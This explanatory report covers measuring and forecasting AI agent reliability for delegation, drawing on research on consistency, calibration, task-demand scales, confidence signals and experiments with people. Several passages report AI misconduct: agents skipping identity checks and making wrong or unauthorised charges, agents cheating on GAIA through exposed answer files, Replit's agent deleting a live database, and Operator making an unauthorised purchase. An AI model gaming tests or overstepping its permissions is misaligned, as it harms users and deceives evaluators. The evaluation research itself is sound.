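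Some rewordings may also have changed the task. In one published example, "the most recent census data available" became "recent census data", which could include an older census. GAIA accepts only an exact match with its answer key, so an agent that reasonably used the older census would fail. The effect of wording alone is therefore probably smaller than the measured effect. However, real users also leave out details when they type in a hurry.

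An office can avoid much of this problem by giving staff a fixed template that it has tested. If staff write their own requests, the test should include a sample of them, because the success rate on one careful prompt may be much higher than the rate on those requests.

### Confidence after the task

Recent models were better calibrated, most clearly Anthropic's, but their discrimination did not always improve. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had better calibration than GPT-5.2 (0.89 against 0.73) and better discrimination (0.72 against 0.57). Gemini 3.1 Pro was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks (0.83 against 0.77), but its discrimination was worse (0.57 against 0.67). On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro was again better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its discrimination was slightly worse (0.72 against 0.75). Each τ-bench figure depends on a small number of failures, so some of these differences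 could be due to chance.

A model can also score well on calibration when its confidence is barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 for calibration on GAIA, but its discrimination was 0.57, barely above chance. Its accuracy was 79%, so it would have had the same calibration score if it had reported complete confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that discrimination was easier on τ-bench because the simulated customer responds to the agent, and a complaint can signal a mistake. Many office tasks are more like those in GAIA, where nobody responds as the agent works. An agent that extracts a renewal date from a contract gets no such signal, so the office has less reason to trust the agent's confidence unless it has tested that confidence on similar work.

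### Wrong charges and refunds

An agent can also complete a task while breaking the rules. The paper describes a booking agent that makes the right change but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. An accuracy test counts this as a success, although someone who had guessed the number could also have had the booking changed.

For the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked the transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions that the airline's policy forbids. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Newer models broke the rules much less often. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-4o found a violation in 64% of runs by Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. GPT-4o found one in 6.4% of runs by GPT-5.5.

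The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The judge rates each violation low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). GPT-5.5 had violations in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. The judge must still have rated at least one violation high, because the average is above 0.5. To set a limit on refunds, the airline needs the 6.4% violation rate and a list of what went wrong, because frequent small errors and rare serious ones can produce the same score.

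### Objections to the study

The researchers acknowledge that their two tests cover a small part of what people delegate. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) for each test, and another might produce a different ranking. Their audit found that an earlier version of the GAIA scaffold lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that needed it. These failures were perfectly consistent, but the scaffold caused them, not the model.

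The audit also found three ways agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the test, and some agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The team blocked all three before producing the final results.

Errors in an answer key distort predictability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 52.8% accuracy and a predictability score of 0.56 on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks, but 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 sound tasks. An office that builds its own test should therefore check the key whenever a good model fails the same task on every run.

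The safety results depend on judgements by GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than some of the agents it judged. The researchers leave human validation of these judgements to future work. The large fall in violations since Claude 3 Haiku is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.5's 6.4% and GPT-5.2's 5.1% is about one run, so a single misjudgement could produce it.

A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability will become redundant as models approach perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. With many runs per task, an agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. Even so, an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts at every task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row,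 so an office that delegates 100 tasks a day would see errors on most days.

Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ten product names wants different answers on each run, and the researchers advise such users to leave consistency out of the score.

The paper also argues that its measures could have given early warning of three well-known failures: an agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database, OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. This is plausible, but nobody ran the tests on those systems beforehand, and it is not yet known how well the scores predict failures in use.

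In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May, so it had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Users of these models can't assume that the old weaknesses remain, or that higher accuracy has removed them.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. On τ-bench, outcome consistency was 0.86 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.79 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain part of the pattern, since it counts a weak model that fails every time as consistent. It can't explain the gap between the two newer Gemini models, whose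 accuracy on these tasks was almost the same.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at errors. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the same distinction applies to a contract summary. They divide a model's error into a consistent part and a part that changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

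Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. Suppose two models each give the right answer 70% of the time on questions with four options. The first gives the same answer to a question on every run, and is right on 70% of the questions and wrong on the rest, so its incoherence is zero. The second is right in 70% of runs on every question and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options. With squared error, its bias² is 0.12 and its variance is 0.48, so its incoherence is 80%.

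The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or programming task. The longer attempts were more incoherent but similarly accurate. An unusually long attempt is therefore not a sign that the answer is wrong, but if it is wrong, another attempt is more likely to give a different answer.

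Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their incoherence rose on the hardest questions because bias fell faster than variance, so the rise doesn't mean that they became more erratic in absolute terms.

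The GAIA results are also mixed. As tasks got harder, some models became more consistent and others less so, and some of the gains in consistency probably came from models failing every time. The two studies give only moderate support to the idea that harder tasks make failures less predictable, and both predate the current leading models. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with a clear right answer and did not test what causes the pattern.

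If the pattern holds, a better model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to map because fewer of them come from tasks the model always fails. Errors that vary between attempts are also easier to reduce by repetition. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so eight answers left about an eighth of it, while the bias stayed the same. Telling models to reason for longer helped less, and did not reduce incoherence for Claude Sonnet 4.

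Averaging works only before anyone acts on the model's answers. An airline can have an agent calculate a refund eight times and compare the amounts, but it has to do so before the agent sends the money.

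## Forecasting success on a single task

If a model reads 80% of contracts correctly in a test, an office can expect it to misread about a fifth of similar contracts, but the average doesn't show which ones. To decide which contracts to delegate, the office needs a forecast for each one. It can make some forecasts from the task alone, before running the model. Others require the model's answer, or several answers to the same question.

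### Rating what a task demands

The most developed way to forecast success from the task alone is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Several of them also worked on the 2024 study of errors on easy tasks, but unlike that study, ADeLe rates every kind of task on the same 18 scales.

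Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, both of which make it harder without requiring more skill.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and level 5 includes anything harder. A written rubric describes every level, with three example tasks for each. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can do a level 2 task, one in a hundred a level 3 task and one in 10,000 a level 5 task. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

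GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 public tests. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

### Abilities set at even odds

The researchers then ran 15 models on all the instances. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each demand level. They left out instances with a higher demand on some other scale, because that demand might have caused a failure. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which an S-shaped curve through these points falls to 50%. For example, LLaMA 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge.

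Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four scales. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model's ability exceeds the demand on the first, third and fourth scales but is two levels short on the second, so ADeLe predicts failure and identifies the second ability as the cause. Averaging the scales would have suggested success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

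Like a 50% time horizon, an ability level is a poor limit for delegation. A pharmacist who took an ability of 4 as permission to delegate level 4 dose calculations would get a wrong dose every second time. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give a simple formula for the chance of success on one scale:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

With this formula, a model whose ability is two levels below the demand has a 12% chance of success. For a 90% chance, the demand has to be 2.2 levels below the ability, and for 99%, 4.6 levels below. No natural science question is easy enough to give LLaMA 3.1 405B a 99% chance, because its ability is only 4.3 and demands start at zero. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, so these margins are rough.

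### Training an assessor on the demand levels

The formula also has to combine the scales. One version takes the geometric mean of the chances, which gives about 52% in the four-scale example because the three easy scales partly offset the hard one. The researchers got better forecasts by training an assessor, a separate predictor that learns from past results how the demands combine. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers for an instance and estimates the probability that a particular model will succeed. Once the ratings exist, training takes about four seconds on a laptop chip.

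They compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was a small LLaMA model fine-tuned for about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The table gives each assessor's discrimination, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones. Brackets show the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, in percentage points.

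| What was new to the assessor | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of familiar tasks | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (3) | 0.84 (4) |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 (2) | 0.74 (5) | 0.79 (8) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (4) | 0.48 (11) | 0.69 (12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked instances as well as the demand levels did. The demand levels did better on new material, probably because a link between certain words and failure in one test may not hold in another. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance.

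An office's contracts don't come from any of these benchmarks, so the bottom row is the best guide to what it can expect. Forecasts for reasoning models worsened most there. Discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of very hard instances, since the best models often succeed even at level 5. The problem is probably worse for today's models, which are much stronger than o1. ADeLe's instances are also all text questions with answers that a program can grade, so the results may not apply to agents.

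Much simpler ratings do almost as well on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, discrimination on new benchmarks was 0.70, against 0.75 for the full set of scales. On familiar tasks, an assessor reached 0.74 using only how unusual, long and guessable each question was. Some of ADeLe's success therefore comes from features such as multiple-choice format, which contracts don't have. An office with a few hundred graded instances of its own could train an assessor on them, which would probably help more than using one trained on exam questions.

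### What "88% accuracy" means

Microsoft helped develop the ADeLe method, and its post *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the results of models like GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B. This figure is probably the discrimination score, because the study measures its forecasts by discrimination and calibration, and GPT-4o's discrimination on familiar tasks is 0.88. If so, given one task the model completed and one it failed, the forecasts rate the completed task as the likelier success 88 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

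Ordinary accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true, has a different baseline. GPT-4o got 71% of the instances right, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The study's calibration plots show how many instances received each range of forecasts, which allows a rough estimate of the assessor's accuracy. If the assessor predicts success whenever its forecast is above 50%, it is right about 83% of the time. For o1, the same estimate gives about 86%, barely better than the 84% from always predicting success.

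The better a model is, the harder it is to beat the baseline of always predicting success. But an assessor that is hardly more accurate than this baseline can still be valuable, because an office mainly wants to know which instances are riskiest.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is a confidence figure that the model gives with its answer. The model produces this figure the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that it matches the model's chance of being right.

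Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. They measured confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical responses, but chose to pass in 27% of those cases. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing made sense only below 67% confidence.

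Larger models are better at forecasting their own success, but the previous section showed that even recent agents were often about as confident when wrong as when right. Asking models about something other than confidence may work better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own effort and ability predicted correctness better than their stated confidence, particularly for open models and harder tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were unreliable, but their scores on single cases often helped to decide when to abstain. An office would therefore do better to ask a model about the specific contract than about contracts in general.

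### Agreement between repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers match. This works best for short answers such as dates and amounts, because two good summaries of the same contract will differ. In the Qwen2.5 study, agreement among ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the confidence labels did. On questions that the models got right 28% of the time, always forecasting 28% would give a Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better. The labels gave 0.17 and agreement gave 0.15.

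Agreement was much less useful in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), for which 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. These are the results for the most common answer to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Model | Wrong overall | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
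|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model repeated the same answer most often, but its consistency was the least informative. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate by just four points. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, so more repeats would not expose these errors. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

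These models date from April 2025, and newer ones answer far more of these questions correctly. But in a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Ding again found that the strongest was overconfident. The two smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain, so agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it may seem.

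### A second model as judge

The third signal is a rating from another model, called a judge, which reads the question and the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Judges can be very accurate when they have an answer key. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers by comparing them with the correct one, and 98 of the 100 gradings checked by hand were right.

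A user who needs a forecast has no answer key, and the same study includes a small test of that situation. Before using the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o look for mistakes in the benchmarks' official answers. A computer scientist then reviewed 50 answers that GPT-4o had rated as surely inaccurate, agreed about 16, disagreed about three and could not tell for the other 31. GPT-4o was right about at least 16 of the 50, and perhaps most of them. But we can't tell what share of all the mistakes it caught, because the review did not include the answers it had accepted.

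A judge is least useful when it makes the same error as the model it checks, because it then confidently approves a wrong answer. The Colombian law test described earlier showed how common such shared errors can be. Style can also mislead a judge. According to *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), models' critiques of their own answers often depend more on how fluent the text is than on whether the reasoning is valid.

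Using the same model to write and judge answers saves money but makes shared errors more likely. On 50 of the GPQA questions, Ding found that correctness had a correlation of 0.19 with GPT-4.1 mini's judgement of its own answers, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.31 with agreement, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance.

### Coverage against error

Whatever signal it uses, the office has to choose a threshold above which it accepts answers. Coverage is the share of instances it accepts. A lower threshold raises coverage but usually lets in more errors. The table shows this for ten invented contracts, listed from highest forecast to lowest. Each row gives the result if the office accepts that contract and all those above it.

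| Forecast | Outcome | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 96% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 93% | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 90% | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 85% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 45% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Accepting everything gives an error rate of 30%. With a threshold of 70%, the office still accepts seven contracts and the error rate falls to 14%. The remaining error is the contract with a 93% forecast. To exclude it, the office would also have to reject four of the six correct answers it still accepts. Confident errors therefore do more damage than doubtful ones, because they limit what any threshold can achieve. These forecasts have a discrimination of 0.71, the same as ADeLe's for o1 on new benchmarks.

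With only ten contracts, the error rate varies too much to be useful for choosing a threshold. Larger sets give a smoother curve. In the ADeLe results, GPT-4o's forecast chance of success was above 90% on about 35% of instances. Because the forecasts were well calibrated on familiar tasks, a user who accepted only those instances would see an error rate of about 5%, compared with 29% across all instances.

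### Accept, escalate or hand over

An instance below the threshold can go to a person or to a stronger model. Suppose a missed error costs $400, a person reads a contract for $60 without making mistakes, a stronger model costs $5 per contract, and the cheap model costs almost nothing. The office should choose the option with the lowest expected cost for each contract, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule.

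| Forecast for the cheap model | Forecast for the stronger model | Cost of accepting the cheap model's answer | Cost of the stronger model | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98% | $12 | $13 | $60 |
| 70% | 95% | $120 | $25 | $60 |
| 45% | 75% | $220 | $105 | $60 |

The office accepts the cheap model's answer to the first contract, sends the second to the stronger model and gives the third to a person. To do this, it needs a forecast for each model. An assessor can supply both forecasts before either model runs. Agreement and judges require an answer first, so the office would have to pay to run the stronger model before finding out whether it was worth using.

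Using the stronger model's average success rate instead would be risky, because contracts the cheap model fails on are often harder for the stronger one too. The stronger model may not even be better at the work. On the GPQA questions, Ding found that passing doubtful cases from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 gave worse results than using the mini model for everything.

If a missed renewal date costs $40,000 instead of $400, all three contracts should go to a person, and the office should accept an answer without review only when the forecast is above 99.85%. The evidence for ADeLe can't support a threshold that high, because ADeLe's calibration plots group all forecasts between 90% and 100% together. Even at lower stakes, a wrong answer can have a forecast above the threshold and go unreviewed, so the office also has to check a random sample of the answers it accepts.

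## Experiments with people using the models

In most offices, a person decides what to delegate to a model, and often the same person decides whether to use the result. Experiments with people measure how well they make these decisions and how often a person and a model succeed when working together. This success rate can be higher or lower than that of either alone.

### The consultants' experiment

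*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group as they did realistic consulting tasks in the early summer of 2023. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, as a measure of ability. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively. The consultants had reason to try hard because their results could affect their annual bonuses.

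About half of the participants, 385, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, which included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers described this work as inside the frontier because GPT-4 had given useful answers to simple prompts for it in earlier tests.

The other 373 advised the head of a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion from the instructions and files, which put the case outside the frontier. They intended the two sets of tasks to be about equally complex for a consultant.

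| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks (inside)** | | | |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| **Brand case (outside)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

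On the shoe tasks, the two AI groups together completed 12.2% more tasks than the control group and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI rated the AI groups' answers about a third higher. Specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers and found a larger gain.

Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that AI users who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31% on the second, compared with 11% for those in the upper half. Some of this difference probably has nothing to do with AI, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

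On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points. Most of the control group solved the case without the model, and the consultants who had access could have ignored it and done the same.

The coherence ratings show why a manager might miss these errors. Graders who weren't told the right answer rated how clear and well argued each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3. The paper's estimates imply a score of about 7 for wrong recommendations written with AI, compared with 6.0 for correct ones written without it. A manager choosing between two such recommendations by the quality of their arguments would therefore often prefer the wrong one.

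### What one outside task can show

The brand case shows that capable professionals can make an error on familiar work by following a model, even when they have the information to avoid it. But because the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, it can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks, or how much accuracy they would lose on a typical one.

An office needs to know how common outside tasks are before it can decide whether the model is worth using. Suppose AI saves $50 on each inside task, and a wrong recommendation on an outside task costs $10,000. A 19-percentage-point drop in accuracy then costs an average of $1,900 per outside task. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, using AI loses money once more than about one task in 39 is outside. We can't tell from the experiment whether the real share is one in 10 or one in 1,000.

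The comparison between the two halves of the experiment is also imperfect. The shoe tasks had no single right answer and graders scored their quality, whereas the brand case had one correct recommendation. The results might partly reflect the difference between generating ideas and making a decision. The researchers call having only one outside task an inherent limitation.

The experiment also didn't test whether consultants would have chosen to delegate the case. The firm gave them a model and encouraged its use, and nearly all of them used it at least once. Their mistake was to rely on its analysis, possibly because they never noticed that it conflicted with the interviews. Or they may have over-delegated rationally, as described earlier, accepting more errors to save effort. The AI groups did finish sooner, but the link to bonuses makes over-delegation less likely to be the whole explanation.

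Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, and the brand case may well be inside their frontier, so the 2023 figures don't show which consulting tasks to keep for people today. Some work is still outside the frontier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. The test judged the models' work against that standard, so it doesn't show whether Epoch's staff would notice the shortfall while using the models.

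### How people generalise from a few answers

Users usually try a model on a few tasks and infer what else it can do, as they would with a new colleague. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these inferences.

Participants in an online survey estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and tracking objects.

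For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, would not affect what they expected of the model in arithmetic. A small language model, BERT, learnt to predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates, with a discrimination of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones, especially wrong answers to easy questions.

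This is a sensible way to judge people, because someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at calculus, but it works less well for models with uneven abilities. When people saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of three football players who swapped places, they became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

### Why a stronger model can do worse at high stakes

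Vafa and colleagues explain the danger with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. After a short trial, users delegate only arithmetic to the weaker model and all three subjects to the stronger one.

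With 100 questions in each subject, the weaker model gets 100 right and none wrong, and the stronger model gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer gains $1 and a wrong one loses 50 cents, the stronger model is worth $150 to its users and the weaker one $100. If a wrong answer loses $5, the stronger model costs its users $300, and the weaker one is still worth $100. The stronger model then does more harm, even though it is at least as good on every question, because its success in one subject leads people to trust it in another.

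To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. The score for each question is:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a person's belief that it will succeed. The weight α is how much more a mistaken belief matters when the model is wrong. A user with weight α should delegate only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a weight of 1 gives a threshold of 50% and a weight of 99 gives 99%. The researchers then rescaled the average to fall between 0 and 1.

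| Delegation threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. Its score of 0.379 means people gave GPT-4 slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. They gave the much weaker Alpaca almost the same chance.

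The evidence for a reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of the gap may be chance. The researchers also used BERT to estimate people's beliefs after a single earlier answer, instead of asking people about each of the eight models. Someone who has used a model for months has seen far more of its mistakes than that.

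In these results, GPT-4 made far fewer errors than Alpaca, but people were no better at anticipating the errors it did make.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Programmers can usually run code to see whether it works, so they should notice more easily than consultants when AI isn't helping. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

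The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning made even less accurate predictions, expecting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

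The developers could tell which tasks would take longer, and their time forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how using the model would affect those times.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code AI produced, and most reported making major changes to it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The model also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The study was too small to determine how much each factor contributed.

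Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. A programmer new to a codebase might save a lot of time with a model, because looking things up by hand takes longer. But they also know less about how the code should behave, so errors are harder to spot. A model may therefore save the most time on work that the user is poorly equipped to check.

### Why the follow-up is hard to read

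METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) found that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

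Some developers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they kept certain tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven. It saves 27 hours out of 100, but if the developer submits only the seven, the trial shows no saving. Because leaving out tasks in this way can hide savings, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the benefit, and that developers were more likely to be saving time with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

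The developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This could be evidence that they had learnt which tasks to delegate to AI, but nobody measured those tasks without AI, so it is unknown whether they were right. In the first trial, the same developers' estimates were wrong even about the direction of the effect, although there are much better grounds for optimism about 2026 models.

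Surveys have a similar problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the project may not need one.

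METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more careful or led them to overcorrect, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of its measures. Two of them had public output available, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A more recent design doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot indicates how quickly the tools are improving, but it covers only one task, which has a measurable result, and has no group without AI.

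### Members of the public with medical symptoms

Consultants and developers know their field, but patients who ask a model about their symptoms usually don't know medicine, and they also have to decide which details to mention. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

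When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the group without an assigned model.

Much of the models' knowledge went unused in the conversations. Some people left out symptoms that the model needed, and some didn't choose the right condition when the model mentioned it among others. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, but the results did not predict how real people would fare. Newer models may ask better questions, but testing a model on complete case descriptions can't show whether they do.

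On a reliability map, a model's success rate and its users' success rate can therefore fall in different zones. A clinic that tested only the model might see a 5% error rate and let patients rely on it to identify conditions. In this experiment, the error rate was above 65% when users typed the questions.

### Training people to use a model

The prompting overview in the consultants' experiment was a small test of training. Itslightly raised quality on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, the consultants who received it spent less time and were correct less often than those who only had GPT-4 (60% against 71%), although a gap in correctness this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. One plausible reason is that learning to get better answers from a model makes people trust it more, including on tasks where its answers are wrong.

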